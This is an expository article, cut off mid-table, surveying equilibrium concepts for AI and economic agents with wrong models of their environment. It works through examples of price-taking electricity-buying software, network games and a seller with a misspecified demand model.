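# Equilibrium among AI agents that hold wrong models of their environment

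## What an equilibrium asks of an agent's beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central tool is the equilibrium, a combination of behaviour that no participant has a reason to change. In the best-known version, which John Nash introduced in 1950, every participant correctly anticipates the others. Real participants, whether people, firms or software, often have an incomplete or wrong picture of their surroundings, but their behaviour can still settle down. Economists and computer scientists have developed a family of equilibrium concepts for such cases, in which an agent may hold false beliefs as long as they pass some test against what the agent observes.

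*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) begins the history of this idea with the economist Frank Hahn. In 1973 he described equilibrium as a state in which agents have stopped learning because new data give them no reason to revise their theories. His description doesn't require those theories to be true. Two years later, Alan Kirman modelled firms whose theories of their environment were mistaken.

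### Games, beliefs and best responses

A game consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. *Ec2010a*, a set of Harvard teaching notes (Liu, 2021), gives a small example called the "game of assurance". Player 1 picks a row while player 2 picks a column, and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

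| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A belief assigns a probability to each thing the other player might do. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose Left with probability *q*, then Top has an expected payoff of *q* and Bottom has one of 2(1 − *q*). A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under the player's belief. Top is therefore a best response when *q* is at least 2/3, and Bottom when *q* is at most 2/3, whether or not *q* is accurate.

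Nash equilibrium brings in accuracy, because each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others actually do. The game of assurance has three Nash equilibria: Top with Left, Bottom with Right, and one in which players 1 and 2 randomise, choosing Top and Left respectively with probability 2/3 each. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Suppose player 1 always plays Bottom, while player 2 plays Right 95 per cent of the time and Left the other 5 per cent. Player 2 earns 1.9 on average and could earn 2, and player 1 cannot do better by changing strategy, so the pair forms a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. The smallest ε that works is a convenient measure, in units of payoff, of how far behaviour is from Nash equilibrium.

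Now suppose player 1 is certain that player 2 will choose Left, and player 2 is certain that player 1 will choose Bottom. They choose Top and Right, and both get nothing. Each has made a best response to a belief, yet player 1 could have gained 2 by switching. The situation is also unlikely to last, because player 1 expected a payoff of 1 and received 0, which even a player who never sees the opponent's move would notice.

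### Hypotheses, choice and a test

An equilibrium concept for agents like these specifies which hypotheses an agent can entertain about its environment, assumes that the agent plays a best response to its beliefs, and sets a consistency condition for testing those beliefs against the data that equilibrium play produces. Nash equilibrium uses the strictest such condition, requiring each player's beliefs to match what the others would do at every point in the game, including points that nobody observes.

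Whether an agent's own data could enforce so strict a test depends on its feedback, meaning what it observes after acting. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, treat feedback as a function $F_i$ that turns everybody's strategies into a message for player *i*. A player who chose $s_i$ and received the message $m_i$ can conclude only that the others' strategies $s_{-i}$ lie in the set

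$$\{\, s_{-i} : F_i(s_i, s_{-i}) = m_i \,\}.$$

The larger this set is, the more room there is for error, and the player's own choice can affect its size. In the main example, player 1 can take a safe payment between 1 and 1.5 or try to match player 2's coin in one of two guessing games. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, and the high-stakes game pays 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. Player 1 learns nothing about player 2 by always taking the safe payment, and always entering the low-stakes game shows only how often player 2 plays heads in that game.

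A player who maximises expected payoff ends up in the high-stakes game whatever they believe, because one of the two guesses always has an expected payoff of at least 2. But Battigalli and colleagues show that a player who dislikes unknown odds may stay with a familiar option permanently, and that the set of possible equilibria grows with this dislike. Their result changes the rule for optimal choice but not the test of beliefs, so weak feedback can matter more for some decision-makers than for others.

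### Missing evidence and missing hypotheses

False beliefs last for one of two reasons. The agent may never see the evidence that would correct them, or it may see plenty of evidence but not have the true hypothesis among those it considers. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish the two and illustrate the second with a fair coin. The agent considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible probabilities of heads. It updates by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted the tosses better. As the tosses accumulate, it becomes nearly certain of 0.6, the closest fit. If the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit a fair coin equally badly, its belief swings forever between near-certainty of one and of the other.

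A model is misspecified if its set of hypotheses leaves out the truth. Berk–Nash equilibrium is designed for such models. In it, agents best-respond to the hypotheses that fit the equilibrium data best.

Self-confirming equilibrium allows players to hold wrong beliefs where they have no evidence. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, still required each player to best-respond to a belief, but the belief only had to be correct along the path of play, meaning what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. Players may be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, from the same year, similarly requires correct beliefs about the consequences of actions taken and allows errors about the rest. Allowing these errors makes no difference in a game with one round of simultaneous moves whose outcome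 everybody sees. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) points out that if play in such a game converges, we should expect it to converge to a Nash equilibrium. When players move in sequence, some branches of the game may never be reached, so a self-confirming equilibrium may not be a Nash equilibrium.

The standard example has three players and goes back to Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps in 1988. The payoffs here come from Fudenberg and Kamada's variant. Player 1 chooses *across* or *down*. If player 1 goes across, player 2 faces the same choice. If both go across, the game ends and each player receives 1. If either goes down, player 3 chooses *left* or *right* without knowing which of them did. Left gives 3 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, and right does the reverse.

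Suppose player 1 expects player 3 to go right, while player 2 expects player 3 to go left. Player 1 thinks going down would yield 0, so he goes across for a payoff of 1. Player 2, who holds the opposite belief, goes across for the same reason. Because player 3 never moves, they can repeat this indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs, though at least one of them must be wrong.

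No Nash equilibrium has this outcome, because in a Nash equilibrium both players would hold the same correct belief about player 3. Let *p* be the probability that player 3 would go left. Going across is optimal for player 1 only if 3*p* ≤ 1, so *p* can be at most 1/3. It is optimal for player 2 only if 3(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, so *p* must be at least 2/3, and no value satisfies both conditions. The distance from Nash is not small, since whatever player 3 would do, one of the other two could gain at least 0.5 by going down. If player 3 would certainly go left, player 1 could gain 2.

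The plausibility of such disagreements depends partly on what players know about each other's payoffs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, give player 3 a stake in the choice. If player 3 prefers right no matter who went down, and everyone knows this, player 2 can predict that player 3 will choose right and so goes down, and the outcome no longer holds. The outcome still holds if player 3's better move depends on who went down, because players 1 and 2 can then attribute different guesses about this to player 3 and keep disagreeing, even though each treats player 3 as rational.

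Experimentation can also correct false beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compare two mistakes that a government might make. In the first, an econometrician sees that high taxes raised more revenue in the years when the ruler levied them, and recommends always setting them high. The peasants then stop planting, revenue falls to zero, and the error becomes obvious. In the second, a false belief makes a good policy look bad, so nobody tries it, no data appear, and the belief can persist indefinitely. Patient players have a reason to experiment, and Fudenberg and Levine report that enough patience rules out outcomes that are not Nash. A self-confirming equilibrium that is not Nash is therefore mainly a prediction about agents that explore little. Even sufficiently patient players can keep false beliefs about play two or more steps away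 from what normally happens.

### Planning with no test at all

Some agents must commit to a strategy before they can compare their beliefs with data. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an autonomous racing car that needs its overtaking policy before race day and the operator of an electricity storage facility who signs up to a demand-management programme. Each agent guesses what game it is in, computes a Nash equilibrium of that conjectured game, and carries out its own part. If the conjectures differ, the resulting combination of strategies may not be an equilibrium of any of the conjectured games or of the real one. Top with Right in the game of assurance was a similar mismatch, though there the players could have agreed about the game and picked different equilibria. Ferguson and colleagues exclude that possibility by studying games with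 a single equilibrium, so any mismatch comes from the agents' models.

In their network games each player chooses a number $u_i$, which one can think of as an investment, and bears the cost

$$J_i(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}u_i^2 - u_i\Big(\sum_j P_{ij}u_j + s_i\Big).$$

The weight $P_{ij}$ measures how much player *j*'s action helps or hurts player *i*, and $s_i$ is an outside shock, such as a change in demand. Player *i* forecasts all the shocks, predicts the joint action $u^{(i)}$, and plays its own component. Together these components make up the realised action $u^\circ$. The game-to-real gap is $J_i(u^\circ) - J_i(u^{(i)})$, the cost that player *i* bears minus the cost it predicted. If the players agree on the network *P*, and no two forecasts of the shocks lie further than δ apart, the main theorem gives

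$$J_i(u^\circ) - J_i(u^{(i)}) \;\le\; \frac{\delta\,\lVert s^{(i)}\rVert \sum_{j\neq i}\lVert P_{ij}\rVert}{\sigma_{\min}(I-P)^2}.$$

The numerator grows in proportion to the disagreement. The denominator is the square of the smallest singular value of $I-P$, which is close to zero when influence barely weakens as it travels around the network. This value can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no single limit covers all networks. Ferguson and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small disagreement can produce an arbitrarily large gap, and they prove the same for small disagreements about the network itself.

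The proof uses an example that can be worked out by hand. Three players stand in a circle, each influenced by one neighbour with weight γ. Each player knows that its own shock is 0.9 but thinks that the other two face a shock of 1. With these numbers, the formulas give the following.

| γ | Predicted payoff (minus the cost) | Game-to-real gap | Upper bound from the theorem | Most a player could gain by changing its action |
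|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 | 46.4 | 0.61 | 21.3 | 0.0020 |
| 0.99 | 4,669 | 6.41 | 2,347 | 0.0022 |

The gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but the predicted payoff grows faster, so the gap shrinks from about 5 per cent of the predicted payoff to about 0.1 per cent. The bound is also very loose here. The last column shows that at γ = 0.99 the players are within 0.0022 of a Nash equilibrium of the real game. Their payoffs still fall short of their forecasts by more than 6, because each player overestimates its neighbour's action by only 0.07 but its own action of nearly 97 multiplies that error in the payoff. An agent can thus be badly wrong about its payoff and still earn nearly the most it could.

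This circle is a special case, chosen to make a proof work. Ferguson and colleagues found in simulations on random networks that costs could exceed or fall short of the predictions by a substantial fraction. They also found that a mistake about the most influential player is not always the most harmful. In a ten-player network, a mistaken forecast of the shock to the most central player raised player 4's cost by 3.11, while the same mistake about a less central player raised it by 3.78.

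### Why artificial agents leave one another out

Unlike the racing car, many artificial agents don't try to model their rivals, partly because they observe too little. A program that buys electricity may observe the price but never the other bids, so price-taking (choosing as if its own action had no effect on the price) is a natural shortcut. Esponda and Pouzo list coarse or limited signals and environments too complex to represent in full among the reasons that people, too, deliberately adopt simplified models.

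Limited computation is another reason an agent may use a wrong model. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, and an agent predicting the others must also consider what they predict about it. It can avoid most of this work by treating the rest of the market or the traffic as a single process with some average behaviour.

The training method can also rule out a correct model before an agent has observed anything. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which adjust behaviour by trial and error to increase reward, come from a theory of a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules. If a developer runs such an algorithm unchanged among other learners, each agent is an independent learner, meaning that it treats the others as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, partly in response to the agent itself. An agent that considers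 only fixed environments cannot represent these changes, however much data it collects.

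## Electricity buyers who take the price as given

In an autonomous demand-response programme, software adjusts the electricity use of homes and buildings as the price changes. *Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty for Dynamic Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2020) uses such a programme to illustrate an equilibrium in which every agent believes that the price is exogenous, meaning independent of what the agents do. The belief is false because their demand sets the price.

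In the example, *N* consumers each use 0, 1 or 2 units of electricity. The price *y* of a unit equals average use, and a consumer who uses *u* units bears a net cost of

$$c(u, y) = uy - u.$$

Here *uy* is the bill and *u* is the benefit, so a unit is worth 1 to the consumer and a negative cost is a gain. Consumers affect one another only through the price, which they jointly determine. Arslan and Yüksel call such a quantity an environment variable. The calculations below use *N* = 10.

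### A price that everyone treats as fixed

A consumer who is certain of the price expects a cost of *u*(*y* − 1). The best choice is to use two units if the price is below 1 and none if it is above 1. At a price of exactly 1, every level of use costs zero.

If all ten consumers expect the same price and it is below 1, they each use two units, which makes the price 2. If they expect a price above 1, they all use nothing, which makes it 0. Their expectation can be correct only if it is exactly 1 and they use ten units in total. Everyone is indifferent at this price, so it doesn't matter who uses the units. For example, five consumers could use two each while the other five use none. Of the 59,049 ways the ten consumers can choose, 8,953 add up to ten units.

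Arslan and Yüksel call this a subjective equilibrium under beliefs of exogenous uncertainty, or SEBEU. Each agent best-responds to the true distribution of the environment variables while wrongly assuming that its own actions don't affect them. In the example, the price is 1 with certainty, and the consumers forecast it perfectly. They are wrong only about what the price would be if they acted differently.

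A consumer who uses two units pays 2 and gets a benefit of 2, so the net cost is 0. Cutting back to one unit would lower the price to 0.9 and the net cost to −0.1. Nobody else can gain. A consumer who uses one unit would push the price to 1.1 by taking another, and one who uses nothing would have to pay more than 1 for the first unit. The most that any price-taker could gain is therefore 0.1 with ten consumers, or 1/*N* with *N* consumers. An SEBEU of this game is thus a 0.1-Nash equilibrium with ten consumers and a 0.001-Nash equilibrium with a thousand.

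### Beliefs about other levels of use

Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, in its 1995 form, gives the consumer a separate price forecast for each level of use. Let γ(*u*) be the probability with which a consumer uses *u* units, $\zeta_u(y)$ the probability that the consumer attaches to price *y* in that case, and $P(y \mid u)$ the true probability. The consistency condition is

$$\gamma(u)\,\zeta_u(y) = \gamma(u)\,P(y \mid u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and } y.$$

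If the consumer never uses *u* units, γ(*u*) is zero and any forecast for *u* satisfies the condition. Deleting γ(*u*) from both sides gives the stricter condition of Nash equilibrium, which also applies to forecasts for amounts the consumer never uses.

With ten consumers, Kalai and Lehrer's condition allows any total from zero to ten. Suppose that total use is five units, so the price is 0.5, and that each consumer believes any change in their own use would raise the price to 1 or higher. They expect no gain from changing and lose nothing by staying put, so everyone stays. The same belief can keep all ten consumers from using any electricity at a price of zero. In reality, the first to use two units would pay only 0.2 for each and gain 1.6. A total above ten is impossible, because anyone using electricity would be losing money and would know that using none costs nothing at any price.

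To find the Nash equilibria, suppose that nine of the ten consumers use *R* units in total. The tenth consumer's cost is then 0 for no units, (*R* − 9)/10 for one and (*R* − 8)/5 for two. Comparing these costs gives the totals for all ten consumers at which a consumer has no reason to change their use.

| A consumer who uses | has no reason to change if total use is |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 9 or more |
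| 1 unit | 8, 9 or 10 |
| 2 units | 9 or less |

Any division of nine units among the ten consumers is an equilibrium, because everyone is content at that total. At a total of ten, anyone using two units would rather cut back, so the only equilibrium has each consumer using exactly one. No equilibrium has any other total. At eight or less, anyone using nothing would want to start, so every consumer would have to use at least one unit, which would bring the total to at least ten. At eleven or more, only consumers using nothing would be content, but if all ten used nothing, the total would be zero.

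The consumers' costs add up to $S^2/10 - S$ when total use is *S*, which gives the following comparison.

| Concept | Total use | Number of combinations | Total cost | Most a consumer could gain by changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBEU | 10 | 8,953 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium | 0 to 10 | 34,001 | between 0 and −2.5 | 1.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 9, or 10 with one unit each | 8,351 | −0.9 or 0 | 0 |

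Total cost is lowest, at −2.5, when consumers use five units in total. Price-takers do worse as a group than the consumers in a nine-unit Nash equilibrium, but correct beliefs would lower their total cost by only 0.9 of the possible 2.5. The remaining 1.6 is due to self-interest, since each consumer ignores how their own use raises the others' bills. This part grows with the size of the market. With a hundred consumers, total cost is −0.99 at a 99-unit Nash equilibrium and −25 at the joint optimum. These totals leave out whoever sells the electricity, so five units is what a buyers' cartel would choose, and not necessarily what is best for everyone.

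A total of five units is also one of Kalai and Lehrer's equilibria. An unfounded fear of high prices can keep consumers at the outcome that is best for them as a group, even though a consumer who used nothing could gain 0.6 by taking two units. Because false beliefs can leave agents better off than correct ones, closeness to Nash equilibrium does not measure how good an outcome is.

### What a record of prices leaves out

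An SEBEU tests an agent's belief by comparing the expected distribution of prices with the actual one, without checking whether prices vary with the agent's own actions. Arslan and Yüksel point out that agents whose beliefs pass this test cannot detect their mistake unless they actively probe. For example, a consumer that uses two units every day at a price of 1 would have to try using one unit to learn that the price would then be 0.9.

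With ten consumers and no other source of variation, one day of lower use is enough. In a large and noisy market, the experiment is much harder. Suppose there are a thousand consumers and outside shocks move the price with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using one unit more or less changes the price by 0.001. To detect a change that small at two standard errors, a consumer would need about 80,000 prices at each of two levels of use. At one price an hour, this would take about 18 years, and the knowledge would be worth at most 0.001 an hour.

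The need for an experiment is less clear when consumers already vary their use. Suppose each of the ten consumers tosses a coin every day and uses two units after heads and none after tails. The expected price is 1, so a price-taker is indifferent and tossing the coin is a best response. If everyone also knows the true distribution of prices, this is an SEBEU. But each consumer's own use raises the price, which averages 1.1 on the days when that consumer uses two units and 0.9 on the others. Each consumer therefore loses 0.1 a day on average, although the belief that price and use are unrelated implies an average loss of zero.

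A consumer could discover this without any experiment, by comparing its bills with its usage. The coin-tossing outcome therefore fails Kalai and Lehrer's condition, which requires correct price forecasts at each level of use that actually occurs. The agents in an SEBEU never make this comparison. Arslan and Yüksel argue that it is more suitable to assume agents ignore such correlations in applications like demand response, where a very large number of units may respond to the same price. That seems reasonable for a simple controller in a big market, but it is harder to defend for software that logs its own actions and has few competitors.

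### Beliefs about a whole sequence of prices

Real demand-response software acts repeatedly, and its actions today affect its situation tomorrow. The general definition covers this case. At time *t*, agent *i* has a state $x^i_t$, such as a building's temperature, and chooses an action $u^i_t$. Its next state depends on its current state, its action, the environment variable $y_t$ and chance. The environment variable depends on all agents' states and actions, on a random shock, and possibly on a state of its own that carries over from one period to the next. Agents observe their own history and past values of the environment variable. They know their own costs but nothing about the other agents or the rule that generates $y_t$.

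Each agent's belief $\zeta^i$ is a probability distribution over entire sequences $z = (z_0, z_1, \ldots)$ of the environment variable. Let $J^i(s^i, z)$ be the expected total cost of strategy $s^i$ if the sequence *z* occurred regardless of what the agent did. A set of strategies *s* is an SEBEU if there are beliefs that satisfy two conditions for every agent:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\zeta^i}\,J^i(s^i,z) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\zeta^i}\,J^i(\tilde s^i,z)\ \text{ for every alternative } \tilde s^i, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \zeta^i = \zeta^s.$$

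The inequality makes the strategy a best response to the belief. The equation requires the belief to match $\zeta^s$, the distribution of sequences that the strategies generate. The agent must therefore know how prices vary over time as well as their average. If high prices tend to follow low ones, for example, the agent must know this and can plan around it. But it ignores its own part in producing the pattern.

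Such an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions if agents may randomise. Arslan and Yüksel's existence theorem covers every model with finitely many states, actions and values of the environment variable, over a finite horizon or an infinite one with discounting. It also covers continuous models in which these quantities are bounded, costs and dynamics are continuous, and agents choose from a suitably limited set of continuous strategies. Agents with the same best responses can play the same strategy. The proof takes any set of strategies, one for each agent, and finds each agent's best responses to the distribution of environment variables that the set generates. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that, for at least one such set, every agent's strategy is a best response to that distribution.

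Sometimes an SEBEU exists only if consumers randomise. Suppose there are nine consumers and each can use either zero or two units. The price must be 1, as before, which requires a total of nine units, but zeros and twos can't add up to an odd number. There is therefore no SEBEU without randomisation. If each consumer tosses a coin to choose between zero and two units, the expected price is 1 and no consumer wants to change.

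### When an agent can safely ignore its influence

The 1/*N* bound in the electricity example is a simple case of a general theorem. Arslan and Yüksel prove that, for any ε > 0, every SEBEU is an ε-Nash equilibrium once there are enough agents. The main assumption is that agents influence the environment variable only through aggregate statistics, such as average use, and that one agent's effect on these statistics vanishes as the number of agents grows. The agents may have different costs and dynamics, but their random shocks must be independent and their costs must stay within a common bound.

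The proof compares two costs for the same strategy. One is the cost that the agent expects, on the assumption that the equilibrium prices will occur regardless. The other is the cost that it would really bear, given that its own actions alter prices and that the other agents respond. In a large enough game these differ by less than ε/2 for every agent and every strategy. For an equilibrium strategy *s* and any alternative $\tilde s$, it follows that

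$$\text{real}(s) \;\le\; \text{expected}(s) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; \text{expected}(\tilde s) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; \text{real}(\tilde s) + \varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because *s* is the best strategy under the agent's belief. The agent's real gain from switching is therefore at most ε.

The two costs converge because a single agent's change of strategy has only small effects. It moves the average slightly, so the price moves slightly, and the other agents react to a slightly different price. Their reactions are also small because the theorem allows only strategies that respond continuously. When the horizon is infinite, discounting makes the distant future negligible. With infinitely many agents, a single agent has no influence on the price, so ignoring that influence makes no difference and every SEBEU is an exact Nash equilibrium.

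Adding consumers is not enough if one of them stays large. Suppose the price is half the factory's use plus half the average use of everyone else. If the factory uses two units and the others use none, the price is 1 and this outcome is an SEBEU. But the factory would halve the price and gain 0.5 by cutting back to one unit, whether it shares the market with ten households or ten million.

Abrupt reactions can also let one consumer have a large effect on the market. Suppose a thousand consumers use software that switches everything off for a day whenever the previous day's price was above 1. One consumer's extra unit raises the price by only 0.001, but if that pushes the price over the threshold, the whole market shuts down the next day. The continuity condition excludes such rules when prices are continuous. This matters in practice because a price cut-off is an obvious rule to program into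 an appliance.

Arslan and Yüksel also work through a dynamic example that can be solved explicitly. One can think of each consumer as the owner of a battery, where *x* is the charge relative to a target and *u* is the energy bought, or sold if negative. The battery's next state is *ax* + *bu* plus a random shock. The cost in each period is

$$qx^2 + ru^2 + 2yu,$$

where the price *y*, measured from its normal level, is average purchases plus noise. A final cost of $qx^2$ applies to whatever charge the battery ends up with. With two periods there is exactly one SEBEU:

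$$u_0 = f_0 x_0, \qquad u_1 = f_1 x_1 + k_N\, y_0.$$

In the first period each owner looks only at their own battery. In the second they also use the first price, which helps predict the next price because it reflects the average charge of all the batteries. If every constant and variance equals 1, the formulas give $f_0 = -0.6$, $f_1 = -0.5$ and $k_N = -0.04/(N + 0.36)$. With ten owners, the weight on the first price, $k_N$, is about −0.004. It shrinks to zero as *N* grows, because the average charge of many independent batteries is almost always close to the target, so the first price reflects little besides noise.

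An owner who understood their own influence would trade a little less. In the second period the weight on their own charge would be −0.455 with ten owners and −0.495 with a hundred, instead of −0.5. This owner would also subtract the effect of their own purchases from the first price before drawing conclusions from it. Arslan and Yüksel derive the best response in full and show that all its coefficients approach those of the SEBEU. They found the Nash equilibria of the same game harder to characterise, and it isn't clear that these are linear. An SEBEU is easier to characterise because each agent solves an ordinary control problem with one decision-maker.

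### Related equilibria in economics

Price-taking is much older than SEBEU. Competitive equilibrium, a basic concept in economics, assumes that buyers and sellers choose what is best for them at the going prices, and that supply equals demand at those prices. Arslan and Yüksel extend this behaviour to settings where prices are random, change over time and affect agents' future situations.

The economist Edward Green had a similar idea in 1980. His subjective equilibrium applied to dynamic markets, but with a restricted set of strategies and no states that carry over from one period to the next. He asked whether price-taking outcomes are Nash equilibria when there is a continuum of firms, each infinitely small, and whether the Nash equilibria of finite markets approach price-taking outcomes as the markets grow. He did not address whether price-taking equilibria exist with a finite number of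 firms, the case Arslan and Yüksel's existence theorem covers.

Another line of work began with a computational problem. Economists commonly study competition between firms over time with Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a firm's strategy depends on the current state of every firm. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010) explain in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* that this quickly becomes impossible to compute as firms are added, and that it is implausible that a firm tracks hundreds of rivals. In a stationary equilibrium, firms instead assume that the distribution of the others' states stays constant at its long-run average. Researchers often call this a mean-field equilibrium, after models in physics that replace the interactions of many particles with an average effect. Weintraub and others developed a version for finitely many firms, called oblivious equilibrium.

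A belief that the population never changes is easier to refute than the beliefs in an SEBEU. Suppose that a hundred firms are each in a good state half of the time, independently of one another. The share in a good state averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A single observation of 47 per cent would refute a firm's belief that the share is always 50 per cent. Arslan and Yüksel make this objection to stationary and oblivious equilibrium in finite populations. Agents in an SEBEU know the full distribution of the fluctuations, so the same observation would not surprise them. Empirical evidence equilibrium, which a later section covers, is intermediate in this respect, since its agents use a simple predictive model that need only match certain observed frequencies.

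Adlakha and colleagues study when a refutable belief can still be a useful approximation. The distribution of firms' states must have a light tail, which in practice means that no firm becomes so dominant that the others need to track its fluctuations. This resembles the condition that the factory violated. Earlier researchers had to compute each equilibrium before checking whether it met the light-tail condition, but Adlakha and colleagues give conditions on the underlying costs and profits that guarantee a light tail in advance.

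These conditions amount to a form of decreasing returns to growth. In one example, firms invest in product quality, and stationary equilibrium works well if each improvement adds less to profit than the one before. In another, firms become more efficient as they gain experience, and this effect must also weaken over time. With increasing returns, a few firms are likely to take over the market, and stationary equilibria may then be poor approximations or fail to exist. Whether a firm can reasonably ignore its rivals thus depends on the economics of the industry as well as the number of firms at the start.

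### Reaching the equilibrium by retraining

An equilibrium may exist and be nearly optimal without being easy to reach. Suppose that all ten consumers' software forecasts that tomorrow's price will equal today's. If today's price is 0.8, everyone uses two units tomorrow and the price rises to 2. The day after, everyone uses nothing and the price falls to 0. The price then alternates between 2 and 0 forever.

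Using the average of all past prices as the forecast doesn't fix this. The average approaches 1, as it should, but everyone still uses two units when the average is slightly below 1 and nothing when it is slightly above, so the price keeps jumping. Consumers buy only on expensive days, and each loses 1 a day on average. This isn't an SEBEU, since anyone who looked at the sequence of prices would see that they alternate.

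Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem under the name performative prediction, where a model's output changes the data that the model is meant to predict. A model is performatively stable if it is optimal for the data that it induces, so retraining on those data leaves it as it is. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020 for a single learner. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend it to several learners that compete for the same population. Player *i* chooses parameters $x_i$ and wants a low expected loss on data whose distribution depends on everyone's parameters. The effect on this loss of a small change in $x_i$ has two parts:

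$$\nabla_i \mathcal{L}_i = P_i + Q_i.$$

$P_i$ is the effect if the data stay as they are, and $Q_i$ is the effect of the shift in the data that the player causes. If players' choices are unconstrained, $P_i$ is zero for every player at a performatively stable equilibrium, while $P_i + Q_i$ is zero for every player at a Nash equilibrium.

The electricity example has the same structure if consumers can use fractions of a unit, with $P_i = y - 1$ and $Q_i = u_i/N$. Setting $P_i$ to zero gives the price-takers' outcome, with a price of 1. Setting $P_i + Q_i$ to zero gives a Nash equilibrium in which each of the ten consumers uses 10/11 of a unit, or about 9.09 units in total.

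Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the number

$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\beta_i\gamma_i}{\alpha}\right)^2}$$

is below 1, and that there is then exactly one performatively stable equilibrium. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most ρ. The constant $\gamma_i$ measures how strongly the data react to the players' decisions, $\beta_i$ measures how strongly player *i*'s best direction of adjustment reacts to the data, and α measures how sharply losses rise as players move away from their best choices. The electricity game fails the test completely. At a fixed price a consumer's cost is a straight line, so α is zero, and a tiny change in the expected price can move the best choice from two units to none.

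*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* uses mapping apps as one of its motivating examples, because their forecasts of travel times influence which roads people take. Suppose a journey takes 40 minutes minus half the average forecast, because forecasts of long travel times keep drivers away. A forecast of about 26.7 minutes is then correct, and each round of retraining on the latest travel times halves the error. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, with travel time falling by 1.5 minutes for each extra minute of forecast, each round would make the error 1.5 times as large.

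Narang and colleagues also build a partly synthetic ride-share market from data on Uber and Lyft in Boston. The platforms set prices using forecasts of demand at different locations. Many riders compare both apps, so demand for one platform depends on the prices of both. The experiment examines how revenue and demand change when a platform's model includes this competition. It is still an open question how performatively stable and Nash equilibria compare in general with the best outcome for everyone involved.

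Moving from a stable equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium again requires experiments, because a consumer who buys two units every day gets no evidence of its own influence. In one of Narang and colleagues' algorithms, the players add small random changes to their decisions, observe how the data respond, and estimate their influence while they continue to adjust. If that influence is linear and the game is strongly monotone, which ensures that there is only one Nash equilibrium, their decisions converge to it.

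## A seller whose model of demand is wrong

The electricity buyers in the last section misjudged their own influence, but they forecast prices perfectly. An agent with a misspecified model may be unable to forecast perfectly, so Berk–Nash equilibrium only requires it to believe whichever of its hypotheses fit best. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) introduced the concept in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. It is named partly after the statistician Robert Berk, who worked out in 1966 what happens to Bayesian beliefs when the truth is not among the hypotheses.

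The main example is a seller with no competitors and no costs. In each period it charges a price of 2 or 10 and observes how many units it sells. Sales at price *p* average 42 − 4*p*, with random variation around this average that has a variance of 1. At a price of 2 the seller sells 34 units on average and earns 68. At a price of 10 it sells 2 units on average and earns 20, so it should always charge 2.

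The seller doesn't know this. It correctly assumes that average sales follow a straight line, *a* − *bp*, and it knows how large the shocks are. But it considers only intercepts *a* from 33 to 40 and slopes *b* from 3 to 3.5, which leaves out the true values of 42 and 4. The economist Yaw Nyarko studied a version of this problem in 1991.

### Why neither price can last

Suppose the seller always charges 2 and sells 34 units on average. Only one line in its model, 40 − 3*p*, predicts that average, so the seller becomes certain of it. The same line predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises its price.

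Now suppose the seller always charges 10 and sells 2 units on average. Many lines fit this, from 33 − 3.1*p* to 37 − 3.5*p*. They all imply sales of between 26.8 and 30 units at a price of 2, so revenue would be at least 53.6, far more than the 20 the seller is earning. It therefore cuts its price. In both cases the seller's belief fits its data perfectly but wrongly predicts sales at the other price.

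If the seller charges 10 in a share σ of periods and 2 in the rest, no line in its model fits the sales at both prices. The best fit is the line with the smallest average squared error:

$$(1-\sigma)\big(34-(a-2b)\big)^2+\sigma\big(2-(a-10b)\big)^2.$$

When σ is small, the best-fitting intercept is 40, the highest the seller considers. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero then gives

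$$b=\frac{3+92\sigma}{1+24\sigma}.$$

The seller will use both prices only if it expects the same revenue from each, which means 2(*a* − 2*b*) = 10(*a* − 10*b*), or *a* = 12*b*. With an intercept of 40, the slope must be 10/3, and the formula gives this slope when σ = 1/36. If the seller charges 10 with a higher probability than 1/36, demand looks steeper and 2 looks like the better price. If the probability is lower, the reverse holds. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the seller therefore charges 2 with probability 35/36 and believes that demand is 40 − (10/3)*p*.

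| What the seller does | Best-fitting line | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
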